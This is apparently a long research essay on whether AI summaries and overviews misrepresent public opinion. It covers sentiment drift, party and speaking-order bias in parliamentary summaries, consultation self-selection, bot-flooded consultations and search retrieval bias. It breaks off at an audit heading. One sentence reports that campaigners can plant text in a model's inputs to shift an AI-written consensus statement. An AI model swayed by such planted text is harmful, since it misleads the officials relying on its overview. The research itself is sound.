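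The second experiment tested whether the summaries changed the sentiment of later posts. The researchers compared how sentiment changed in the days after a hashtag left the trending list, using 2,209 hashtags to which Weibo had added summaries and 2,728 without. Relative to hashtags without summaries, later posts became 0.04 points less positive where the summary was positive and 0.01 points more positive where it was negative. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, few users may have seen the summaries, which were available only in the mobile app. Readers had to open the hashtag, scroll down to a folded summary and click again to read it in full. An overview at the top of a page of search results would be much easier to notice.

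### Changes of sentiment in news and reviews

Political pressure is a less likely explanation for the results of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025). Four models summarised 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, 21.86 per cent of summaries had a different label from their source.

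That headline figure combines changes in every direction. The figures below add up the separate changes to give the percentage of all summaries that moved into and out of each category.

| Source | Model | Into neutral | Out of neutral | Into negative | Out of negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-3.5 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| News | Llama 3 8B | 11.2 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| News | Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 9.7 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
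| News | Phi-3 mini | 15.5 | 9.9 | 7.4 | 13.8 |
| Reviews | GPT-3.5 | 11.3 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Reviews | Llama 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Reviews | Llama 3.2 3B | 9.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Reviews | Phi-3 mini | 28.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 9.1 |

In all eight rows, more summaries moved into neutral than out of it, and more moved out of negative than into it. This shift is strong for product reviews but weak for news. With GPT-3.5, 87 of the 1,000 news summaries became negative and 113 stopped being negative. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a difference this large would occur about once in 15 experiments. The difference is even smaller for Llama 3 8B.

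GPT-4o-mini's labelling errors probably inflate the headline figure. Alessa and colleagues checked the model on 500 Amazon reviews, and its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92 per cent of the time. If it mislabels 8 per cent of reviews and, independently, 8 per cent of summaries, about 15 per cent of pairs will seem to change even if the summaries are perfect. Three of the four summarising models had roughly that rate of change on reviews. In practice, some errors would affect a review and its summary alike and cancel out. Random errors should also shift about as many texts in each direction, so they cannot easily explain the drift to neutral. The researchers did not check the labels on news interviews, which have no star ratings and whose tone is harder to judge.

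The reviews also contradict the idea that models favour agreeable content in general. The summaries lost praise as well as criticism. With GPT-3.5, 7.6 per cent of summaries were not positive when the original review was, and 4.0 per cent were positive when the review was not. A summary could also be harsher than its review. One customer wrote a long, mixed review of a Samsung tablet, calling it fun, light and sometimes very fast before deciding to return it. GPT-3.5's summary kept the praise for the customisation and the apps but left out the speed and the looks, and most of it was about the faults. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative.

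All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026. The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues collected in February and March 2026 are more recent evidence for the direction of the drift. But both studies tested only summaries of single texts.

### Chatbots and moderate opinions

A Financial Times analysis extends the case from tone to political opinion. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (28 March 2026), the data journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots draw people away from extremes. He used tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society to estimate how conversations with chatbots would change people's positions. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that the data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. On average, Grok moved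 people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left. All four moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme beliefs, even when the chatbot knew the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as a link between vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

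The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch criticised the method in UnHerd (2026). According to him, language models simulated the users, and Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as 80 per cent of the original position plus 20 per cent of the chatbot's answer. The weights supposedly reflected research on persuasion, but that research tested models that were told to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots are not.

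If this description is right, the method largely guarantees the result. If a hardliner is at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a chatbot's answer is at 6, the formula moves the hardliner to 9.2. It would move anyone at the end of the scale inwards unless the chatbot's answer was just as extreme. The analysis really shows that chatbots' answers lie nearer the centre than hardliners' views. That is useful to know, but it concerns conversation rather than summarising. A chatbot that gives moderate answers about immigration might still report accurately that 40 per cent of respondents want the border closed. To link the two, someone would have to test whether models with more moderate answers also write more moderate summaries of the same responses.

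### How softening could arise

Repetition is the simplest reason for a model to favour the majority. If 300 responses mention prices, the model is likely to write a sentence about prices. DeliberationBank's results fit this explanation. Summaries scored better on questions where opinions were concentrated, such as tipping, than on the question about internet influencers, where opinions were scattered. Scores also stopped improving once the input reached about 100 opinions, which suggests that further responses mostly repeated earlier ones.

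This seems to contradict Amazon's review summaries, which included very rare complaints. The design of the systems may explain the difference. In DeliberationBank, the model read the full opinions, so it saw a common argument hundreds of times. A model that receives only a list of themes doesn't see that repetition. The same model might underrepresent rare opinions in one system and overrepresent them in another. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same responses twice, once in full and once as a list of themes.

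Unusual responses are also at a disadvantage because they are hard to group with others. One sentence can cover ten people who call a charge "unfair", "unjust" or "a rip-off", but a kombucha brewer's use of AI fits under no common heading. The model has to give that one person a sentence, fold the case into a vague phrase such as "specialised hobbies", or omit it. The vague phrase includes the brewer, but an official couldn't tell from it what the brewer said. An overview could similarly reduce a dialysis patient's objection to a road charge to "accessibility concerns".

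Training towards an agreeable tone could explain why criticism becomes milder. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people compare pairs of its answers and train it to produce the kind they prefer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) presents a proof that this method greatly over-represents the majority's preference when people disagree. In the simplest case, the model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers. After training, its odds of giving the preferred answer equal the odds that a person prefers it, raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version. If 60 per cent of people prefer a mild summary and 40 per cent a blunt one, the odds are 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, they become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes the mild version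 98 per cent of the time. The majority here is among the people who judged the answers during training. They have no connection with a consultation, but their taste in tone would affect every overview the model writes.

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) measured how preference training makes summaries more neutral. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and compared versions with and without preference training. Preference training reduced the variance of sentiment (how widely the summaries ranged from very positive to very negative) by 30 to 40 per cent. For example, a plain statement of fact might replace a phrase like "deeply concerning". Three people who judged 50 pairs of summaries also found the preference-trained versions more neutral.

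Their explanation is harder to accept. They attribute most of the loss to the penalty β, and report that summaries became more neutral as β rose from 0.05 to 0.2, with the variance falling from 0.184 to 0.073. But the penalty holds the model close to its earlier version, which was more expressive, with a variance of 0.210, so a stronger penalty should have preserved more of the emotion. Until someone resolves this, the study is better evidence that preference training flattens summaries than it is for the cause.

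Other writing tasks suggest a bias towards approval as well as neutrality. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), researchers had models fill in sentences in scientific papers that cite earlier work. When the human author had criticised the earlier work, the model's sentence supported it in 12.5 to 31.1 per cent of cases. The reverse change happened in only 3.6 to 7.6 per cent. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists found that AI summaries of life interviews described events too positively and underemphasised emotionally weighty ones.

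The format of the text can overcome this tendency. In the limitations sections of scientific papers, where readers expect criticism, the models wrote far more critical citations than the human authors had. A government template with a heading such as "Concerns raised" might similarly lead a model to fill that section with objections, even if few respondents raised any.

Studies of rewriting disagree on whether models make text more neutral or more emotional. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 tended to make arguments more neutral when it improved them, although the average sentiment hardly changed. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that edited essays increased positive language by 37 to 54 per cent and negative language by 24 to 38 per cent, while human editors changed little. A summariser has less room than an editor to add emotional words for emphasis, but the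 result still makes it doubtful that all models flatten emotion whenever they handle a text.

### Softening and inflation in the same overview

A summary can both soften an opinion and inflate it, because softening changes how strongly a sentence expresses the opinion and inflation changes how many sentences the opinion gets. Browser summaries show that a model can also treat kinds of negativity differently. Xia and colleagues found that summaries reduced fear in 21 per cent of the articles that expressed it and introduced it into 12 per cent of those that did not. In Perplexity's Comet browser the figures were 17 and 14 per cent, so fear stayed close to its original level while anger declined.

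An overview can also favour common reasons and still give a minority position too much room. Suppose a tenth of respondents oppose the charge. The overview might give them a third of its text but discuss only the cost to drivers, leaving out the objections of patients, carers and night workers. Opponents as a group would be over-represented even though most of their reasons were missing.

In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, strong opponents got three of the ten sentences and mild opponents got one. If the model softens all three sentences about strong opponents, so that "scrap it" becomes "some residents have reservations", the reader sees four mildly negative sentences and no strongly negative ones. The representation ratio of strong opposition falls from 3.0 to zero, while that of mild opposition rises from 0.67 to 2.67. The ratio for negative opinion as a whole stays at 1.6.

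A study of tone would find that this overview softens criticism, but a count of positions would show that it inflates opposition. An official relying on it would expect broad resistance that a few concessions could settle, but the strongest resistance came from a tenth of respondents, who wanted no charge at all.

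## The case that the tilt follows party, language and speaking order

A third view is that the important errors in AI overviews are omissions that depend on who expressed an opinion and where it came in the input, and have little to do with how negative or extreme it was. If a furious speech and a mild one both came halfway through a debate, the model would be equally likely to leave out either one. The overview could still exaggerate the extremes or the middle, but only because of who happened to speak when.

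The main evidence comes from the European Parliament. In *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) examined which speakers' contributions language models kept when summarising plenary debates. The first version of the study covered 93 debates from 2019 to 2025, with 2,976 speeches by 719 speakers. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller open-weight models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral 7B. A later version tested five models on 50 debates from 2005 and 2006 and also compared languages.

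### Matching each speech to the summary

Each model first condensed every speech into notes under fixed headings, such as the issue, the speaker's position, the argument and any proposal. It then wrote a report on the whole debate from these notes. To check the report, the researchers had a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3, reconstruct each speaker's notes from the report alone. Qwen3 could not reconstruct notes for speakers the report never mentioned.

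The researchers compared the reconstructed notes with the originals using BERTScore, which matches words in two texts by meaning. Identical texts score 1 and an empty reconstruction scores 0, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of a speech survived. When four different models reconstructed the same 147 speeches, their scores correlated at 0.74 or higher, so the choice of Qwen3 probably made little difference. The use of BERTScore is a bigger concern. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) note that existing automatic measures agree poorly with human judgements of faithfulness. They propose checking instead whether a summary preserves the reasoning that speakers gave for or against a proposal.

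The method has two further limits. It compares the report with the notes rather than the speech, so it can't detect anything lost when the model wrote the notes. It also counts members as omitted if the report doesn't name them, even if it includes their opinion in a line such as "several members feared job losses". That is reasonable for a parliament, where voters want to know who said what, but a consultation overview rarely names respondents and can represent an opinion without doing so.

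### Speaking order and summarising in stages

The researchers fitted a curve to each model's scores against speaking order. The values below are calculated from the published coefficients and show the shape of the curves better than their exact height. "One step" means the model wrote the report from all the notes at once.

| Model | One step: first speech | Middle | Last | In stages: first speech | Middle | Last |
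|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

With Phi-4, the last speech scored nearly four times as high as one in the middle. Phi-4 and Mistral left out many of the middle speakers. The two larger models favoured early speeches instead, and with GPT-4.1, scores did not dip significantly for speeches in the middle.

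The curves became flatter when the model summarised in stages, first condensing all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately, then combining the results into a report. Mistral's average score doubled from 0.07 to 0.14, although its reports became longer. Phi-4's rose from 0.10 to 0.13 with no change in length relative to the source. GPT-4.1's average barely changed, and Claude's fell slightly, with the largest loss for early speakers. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention raised the average for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but with Claude the early speakers benefited most.

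A report that gives every speaker the same space can still give more space to one side. If 40 of 60 speakers oppose a road charge, opponents get two thirds of such a report. That meets the proportional standard, with speakers as the baseline.

### Language and party

The later version found that reports were less faithful to speakers of lower-resource languages, which have less training text. The gap persisted when models summarised in stages. It also appeared when they worked from the Parliament's official translations, so poor machine translation can't fully explain it. Speaking order had a larger effect than language.

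Machine translation quality varies between languages. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) compared models' translations of European Parliament speeches with the official ones. On a 0-to-100 measure of shared wording, translations into English scored 48.7 from Spanish and 34.9 from Estonian. The paper's dataset contains 72,234 passages, each in 21 languages, so researchers could use it to test whether a model summarises the same speech differently in Spanish and Estonian. That would separate the effect of language from differences in what Spanish and Estonian members talk about.

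How well the models represented speakers also varied by party. In the first version, Claude represented members of The Left more faithfully than members of other groups, especially Identity and Democracy, a far-right group. Phi-4 also favoured The Left once it summarised in stages. In the later version, most models represented left-of-centre parties more completely. For the smaller models, this difference was measurable only when they summarised in stages, because their one-step reports left out too many speakers from every party.

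The researchers present the party differences in charts, which show the direction more clearly than the size. Their comparison accounts for when each member spoke, but the first version's calculation included only speaking order and party, so differences in the speeches themselves could contribute to the gap. For example, if members of The Left made more concrete proposals, their speeches might be easier for a model to summarise, whatever their politics.

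### Omission and misreporting

A report can misrepresent a speaker by leaving out what they said or by attributing to them something they didn't say. Cunningham and colleagues separated these errors by splitting BERTScore into recall and precision. Recall is high if the reconstruction covers the original notes well, and precision is high if the original notes support its content.

Suppose a member opposes a road charge because of its cost, the lack of buses and the effect on hospital patients. A report that includes only the cost has high precision but low recall, and it makes the member's case look weaker. A report that wrongly describes the member as denying climate change has low precision, and it may make the opposition look more extreme.

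Left-of-centre parties had higher recall, especially with Claude, so their advantage was mainly that more of what they said got into the report. This does not show that models reported the other parties accurately. The researchers gave any speaker missing from a report a precision of 1, since the report had said nothing false about them. A party whose members were often left out could therefore have high average precision even if the report misrepresented the few it included. Calculating precision only for speakers who appear in a report would avoid this.

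### Extremes, sides or small groups

A bias towards the left would explain both why a far-right group lost space and why The Left did best. The later version's finding about left-of-centre parties in general supports this explanation. A bias against extremes should also have harmed The Left, which sits at the opposite end of the chamber. So should a bias against small groups, because The Left was the smallest group in the 2019–2024 parliament.

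A member's group, though, like a newspaper's leaning, is only a rough guide to how extreme a speech is. The effect on negative opinion is also unclear, because groups at both ends of the chamber often oppose proposals. A report that drops objections from the far right and keeps those from the far left might contain the usual amount of opposition but give the wrong reasons for it.

A direct test would estimate each speaker's position from the speech and again from the summary. *Machine Minds and Political Divides* (Greene, Cross and Greene) describes such a comparison for European Parliament speeches. The comparison could show whether summaries shift speakers' apparent positions towards the centre, the extremes or one side.

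Lerner and Yvon tested how well five models translated speeches from 2011. For each of 420 language pairs, they ranked eight political groups by translation quality. Speeches from the large groups of both left and right were translated better than those from outsiders such as members without a group and the European United Left, the predecessor of The Left. So the political family that benefited in Claude's summaries was at a disadvantage in translation.

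Both results can be right, because the studies used different models and tasks. Outsiders may also use less familiar phrases, which could lower a translation's score without changing the opinion. But a system that translates consultation responses before summarising them could combine the two biases, and a test of the summariser alone would miss the translation bias.

### The "Polarization Index"

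AI summaries of US news also show evidence of a partisan lean. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (*When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*) had four models summarise 20,344 articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ issues. Each model wrote a pro-Democratic, a pro-Republican and a neutral summary of every article. They then measured how well a classifier could tell the neutral summaries from each partisan set.

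Their Polarization Index is the classifier's success rate at separating pro-Democratic from neutral summaries, minus its success rate at separating pro-Republican from neutral ones. Rates of 80 and 83 per cent, for example, would give an index of -3 per cent. A negative index means the neutral summaries resemble the pro-Democratic ones more closely than the pro-Republican ones. The average index ranged from -2.05 per cent for LGBTQ+ issues to -3.63 per cent for guns, where the most negative value was -9.49 per cent.

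Despite its name, the index doesn't measure polarisation. A model that exaggerated or softened both sides equally would score zero. Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite the study to support their finding that summaries under-represent the centre, although most of their own models leaned right.

The index also doesn't compare the summaries with the source articles. If the articles leaned towards the Democrats, a faithful summary would too. And if a model wrote caricatures when asked for a Republican view, the classifier would easily recognise them, which would push the index below zero even if the neutral summaries were balanced.

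In one of the researchers' examples, a model's summary of an article about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico was meant to be neutral but said the incidents showed an "urgent need for gun control". The researchers chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens. All four models, LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM 2, date from 2023, so their leans may not carry over to the models of late 2026.

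### Disagreement about order

Other studies have found no effect of order. Huang and colleagues ran 195 tests on FairNews, comparing summaries of randomly ordered articles with summaries for which a left, centre or right article came first. None of the differences was significant, and the average effect was only 0.061 standard deviations. But each input contained three to nine articles and fewer than 5,000 words, so there was little text in the middle to overlook. The European Parliament debates were longer, with up to 70 speeches.

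The later version of DeliberationBank reports no meaningful order effect with 500 or 1,000 comments, and length can't explain that result. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen3 model on two topics and looked for scores that rose or fell along the list. That test could miss a dip in the middle, though a large one should have been visible in the paper's charts.

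Repetition is a more likely explanation. A model may skip comment 480, which says that tariffs raise prices, but if comments 12 and 950 say the same, the summary will still include that view. In the European study, a speaker had to be identifiable in the report, so an earlier speaker's similar argument couldn't make up for omitting a later one. If repetition is the explanation, order would matter most for opinions that nobody else repeats.

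Order can also matter when similar sources are grouped together. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024), Olabisi and Agrawal found that summaries favoured whichever dialect group came first in the input. The gap between groups was smallest when the texts were shuffled, while the general quality of the summaries hardly changed. A consultation file may be grouped in a similar way if officials list organisations before individuals, or if a campaign sends hundreds of objections on the last day. A model that favours the end of its input would then over-represent the campaign, and one that favours the beginning would under-represent it, even if how extreme the objections are has no effect on either model.

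## The case that the tilt is already in the inputs

On a fourth view, the model mostly reproduces a tilt that is already in its input. People with strong feelings respond more often than others, campaigns multiply some opinions, and search software may pick texts that favour one side. If a campaign sent hundreds of objections, even a model that favoured no part of its input would give them a lot of room. The overview would have a representation ratio close to 1 for every opinion when compared with its sources. The ratio for opponents might still be 2 or more when compared with the population, and a better model would reproduce the same error.

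### Who responds

Some of the best evidence that critics turn up more often than supporters comes from meetings about housing. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) coded residents' comments on proposals for more than one new home from the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston. Between 2015 and 2017, 63 per cent of comments opposed the proposal, 14.6 per cent supported it and the rest were neutral.

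The study measured local opinion using a 2010 referendum on repealing a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning rules. In the same towns, 56 per cent of voters wanted to keep the law. Support for the law was highest in Cambridge, at 80 per cent, but even there only 40 per cent of comments supported new housing.

Many people may sincerely support a state law and oppose a building next door. Einstein and colleagues expected this, so part of the gap reflects a real difference of opinion rather than who attended. But they also point out that affordable housing usually meets more opposition than market-rate housing, so the referendum may understate support for new homes in general.

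They attribute the attendance to the way a new building's costs fall on a few neighbours while its benefits are spread thinly over a whole region. Some of the people who would gain most, the future residents, still live elsewhere. Massachusetts law adds to the imbalance by requiring towns to mail hearing notices to the owners of nearby property. Speakers were also older than other voters, at 59 on average against 51. In the town of Arlington, renters were 39 per cent of the population but 22 per cent of speakers. But older speakers were no more likely than younger ones to oppose a project, so giving extra weight to young people's comments would probably not have corrected the imbalance.

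Opponents were more likely to bring up traffic, flooding, safety and the environment, while supporters were more likely to mention affordability. An overview with one sentence per theme could therefore give more sentences to opponents' concerns, adding to the tilt that attendance had already produced.

A moderate difference in motivation to respond can turn a minority of the population into a majority of respondents. Suppose 30 per cent of a city's 10,000 adults oppose a road charge and the rest support it. If 2 per cent of supporters and 6 per cent of opponents respond to the consultation, officials receive 140 responses in favour and 180 against, so opponents make up 56 per cent of respondents. In general, if opponents are three times as likely to respond and make up a share *p* of the population, their share of the responses is 3*p* / (1 + 2*p*).

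| Opponents among residents | Opponents among respondents | Ratio of the two shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 67% | 1.67 |
| 60% | 82% | 1.36 |

If more than a quarter of residents oppose the charge, opponents look like the majority. A larger consultation would not correct this, because the overall response rate does not appear in the formula. If ten times as many people responded in the same proportions, officials would get the same wrong answer and be more confident in it.

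By the same reasoning, if opinion on the actual projects matched the referendum vote, opponents were roughly five and a half times as likely as supporters to speak at the Boston meetings, leaving aside neutral comments.

Self-selection can also under-represent moderate opinion. Suppose 15 per cent of the public are strongly against a policy, 15 per cent are strongly for it and 70 per cent are somewhere between. If people at both ends are three times as likely to respond as everyone else, each end makes up 28 per cent of the responses and the middle only 44 per cent. Strong opinions are then held by 30 per cent of the public but expressed in 56 per cent of the responses. Someone who compared an overview of these responses only with the population would see a bias towards the extremes and might blame the model.

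Online reviews show this pattern. Verena Schoenmueller, Oded Netzer and Florian Stahl analysed more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that most ratings on most platforms were extreme, according to Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive*. On Yelp, the least frequent reviewers gave one or five stars in 57 per cent of their reviews, compared with 36 per cent for the most frequent reviewers of the same restaurants. In an experiment, people asked to review the last product they had used wrote less extreme reviews than people who could choose which product to review. Karaman (2020), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, likewise found that asking customers for reviews made the results less extreme and more representative.

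However, most of the extreme reviews were positive. Satisfied customers were much more likely to post than customers with negative or moderate opinions, the opposite of what happened at the planning meetings. One likely reason is that shoppers choose what they buy, while residents don't choose what gets built next door. Amazon's early summaries gave rare complaints too much room relative to the reviews. But if unhappy buyers seldom write reviews, a summary that exaggerates complaints could by accident reflect the experience of buyers in general more closely than the reviews do.

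Technical consultations may attract specialists more than angry people. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared government consultations on AI policy in three countries. Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Academics sent 57.5 per cent of the Colombian responses and civil society organisations only 4.1 per cent. Individuals sent 74 per cent of the American responses. Aaronson and Moreno argue that the few people who answer such calls tend to be policy insiders. A faithful overview of the Colombian responses would mostly describe what academics think, which need not be negative or extreme.

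### Campaigns and automated responses

Individual motivation might make one side a few times more likely to respond, but an organised campaign can skew the responses far more. When the UK consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, all but 2,444 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that 26 per cent of individual vapers' responses to a consultation on vaping reforms contained text from a template. The template was part of a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. People who copy an industry template may still believe what it says, so an analyst can't simply discard their responses as fake.

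Automated responses are a different problem because there may be no person behind them. In October 2023 the UK government opened a consultation on its plans for a "smokefree generation" and on youth vaping. It received 118,756 responses, according to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). The Department of Health and Social Care identified 90,835 of them, or 76 per cent, as the work of bots and analysed the remaining 27,921. Among people who answered the question about disposable vapes, 79.6 per cent agreed there should be restrictions and 18 per cent disagreed.

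Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later obtained more detail through a freedom of information request and published their findings in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. If the department had counted every response, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Removing the bots reversed the apparent balance of opinion, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). An overview that repeated the raw figure would have given opposition a representation ratio of about 4.5 if the baseline were the valid responses, but 1 if it were all responses.

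An AI overview of the raw responses would have depended on which parts of the form the model read. The flagged responses contained no written comments, and all but two of them answered only three multiple-choice questions. A system that counted the multiple-choice answers would have reported that four in five respondents rejected the restrictions. A system that read only the comments would have produced the same overview with or without the bots. A system that did both might have put "81 per cent opposed" above a list of reasons written mostly by people who wanted restrictions. Officials might have noticed the contradiction, but only if they read past the headline figure.

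The Guardian described the bots as AI, but Maani and Gilmore did not identify the technology, and a simple script could have filled in forms that needed no writing. A language model would let a future campaign attach a different comment to every form, and those comments would reach the writing stage. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that AI makes fake responses much harder to spot, and that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. The danger may be greater outside national government. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a newspaper report in which the researchers warn that consultations with fewer resources to screen responses may be easier to influence.

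Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification because the department has not disclosed its exact methods and refused requests for some of the data. It did say that the flagged responses did not fit the path that people follow through the form, and that many were duplicates arriving rapidly from a small number of internet addresses. If about 17,000 of the flagged responses, just under a fifth, had expressed the views of real people, there would have been as many opponents as supporters. That seems unlikely, because over 99.9 per cent of the flagged responses disagreed with the restrictions and none included a comment.

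Suspicions of bot activity can also be wrong. An opinion piece in The Critic describes a European Union consultation that drew many objections to higher prices for vaping liquid. A commentator suggested that the European Commission should disregard the results because of apparent bot activity. Journalists at Clearing The Air, a harm reduction website, used language models to examine the responses and found little repeated text and no suspicious surges. This does not prove that every response was genuine, because a campaign could use AI to vary its wording. But if officials had deleted the responses on suspicion alone, they might have removed those of thousands of real opponents, and even an accurate overview of the rest would then have understated opposition.

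Campaigners can also write text aimed at the model instead of the official. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes how text planted in the inputs can shift an AI-written consensus statement by an amount that depends on the balance of opinion.

The vaping consultation was still unrepresentative after the bots were removed. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48 per cent of individual respondents but 26 per cent of the population. Only about 1 per cent of respondents were aged 13 to 17, although that group is nearly 6 per cent of the population and vaping among them was one of the main reasons for the consultation.

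### Which texts the software retrieves

In a search engine's AI overview, which has no respondents, the ranking of web pages can have a similar effect. The software looks for pages that match the question, which favours pages that use the questioner's vocabulary. Supporters of a road charge might call it a "clean air charge" and opponents a "car tax". A search for either phrase will tend to find pages by the side that uses it. Likewise, the question "Why is the road charge unfair?" matches a critic's article better than a defence of the scheme.

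Officials can produce the same effect within a consultation. If they ask a chatbot what concerns people raised in the responses, it will look for passages about concerns. The overview may answer that question well, but someone who reads it without knowing the question could take it as an account of all the responses.

A small change of wording can matter when it changes the proposal. In the vaping consultation, 79.6 per cent of respondents supported restrictions on disposable vapes, but 69 per cent wanted those restrictions to be a ban on sale and supply. A search about "restrictions" could retrieve the higher figure and a search about a "ban" the lower one, and both figures would be correct.

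The way software ranks pages can also favour some opinions over others. If it ranks them by clicks or links, a furious article that people share widely can displace a dull one with a more typical opinion. If it ranks established institutions higher, the ministry's own page may come first, and ministries usually describe their policies favourably. This could favour supporters of a government plan and leave out a residents' group with a small website. News articles are selective too, because journalists have already chosen whom to quote.

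A strict cut-off magnifies small differences in ranking. In a hypothetical case, there are equal numbers of articles for and against a policy, and relevance scores follow a bell curve on each side. If the critical articles score half a standard deviation higher on average, they make up about 71 per cent of the top tenth and 80 per cent of the top hundredth. A system that passes ten pages out of a thousand to the model uses only the top hundredth. Retrieval does not always have a large effect, however. On Weibo, the selection of posts accounted for only about a tenth of the shift towards positive sentiment.

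The question can matter for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, because they are common in political searches. Shir Weinbrand, a PhD student at Queensland University of Technology, mapped them across more than 17,000 Australian search results from April to June 2025, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026). The searches concerned political issues, elections, politicians and political news. Nearly half produced an AI Overview, although Google states that it does not show them for news queries.

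Searches about political issues produced longer and more structured summaries, often without prominent links to sources beside the text, while searches about political news and processes tended to produce shorter ones. Two people interested in the same law might therefore get a long explanation or a few lines, depending on whether they searched for the issue or the latest news. For some searches, most often about political figures and sensitive topics, Google displayed a message that no overview was available, without explaining why.

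Weinbrand mapped where AI Overviews appear and how they are built, but did not measure whether their sources lean towards one side. To measure that, a researcher could ask about the same policy in supportive, critical and neutral words, label the stance of every page the system used, and compare those stances with those of lower-ranked pages. If the mix of stances differed between the three wordings, that would be evidence of a tilt in how pages are selected, even if the model summarised every page perfectly.

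### Why a consultation is not a poll

An overview is just as misleading when its tilt comes from the inputs. In the road charge example, "most respondents opposed the plan" is a true statement about 320 people, but 70 per cent of the city's residents favour the plan. The model did not create the skew, but anyone who publishes the overview without saying who responded passes it on.

Defenders of consultations can reply that the purpose is to find out why people object and what officials have overlooked, which does not require a representative sample. Cuttner, Hubert and Montagnes take this argument furthest in a theoretical model of planning meetings. In the model, a developer needs to know how strongly the neighbours oppose a project because they might sue to stop it. Supporters won't sue, and their attendance makes the depth of opposition harder to judge, so inviting them for balance would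 make the meeting less useful to the developer. A ministry, however, also has to consider the people who would benefit.

Officials sometimes treat consultations differently from polls. In the vaping consultation, 307 respondents disclosed links to the tobacco industry. The UK government summarised their views but did not consider them when deciding its policy, because an international treaty obliges it to protect health policy from the industry's interests. A pollster who ignored respondents because of their employer would distort the result.

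But the same government also used the consultation much like a poll. It reported answers to a tenth of a percentage point and cited "widespread support" for regulating non-nicotine vapes and other nicotine products, which 59.6 and 52.9 per cent of respondents, respectively, had favoured. If a government justifies a policy by citing the share of respondents who favoured it, the fact that a consultation is not a poll doesn't answer concerns about who responded.

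The reply also weakens the defence of the summariser. If the shares of respondents on each side are a poor guide to public opinion, reproducing them exactly adds little to an overview. The city council would learn more from reading why 180 people object to the charge, and which of their problems it could solve, than from reading that they made up 56 per cent of respondents.

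## Whether existing measurements can detect the tilt

The four views differ on where the tilt arises between the public and the finished overview, so testing them requires measuring opinion at each proposed point. Most studies so far have measured only one or two of these points, often using sentiment or party labels as a stand-in for opinions. An audit of a policy overview would track the opinions themselves from the public to the finished overview.

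### How an audit works

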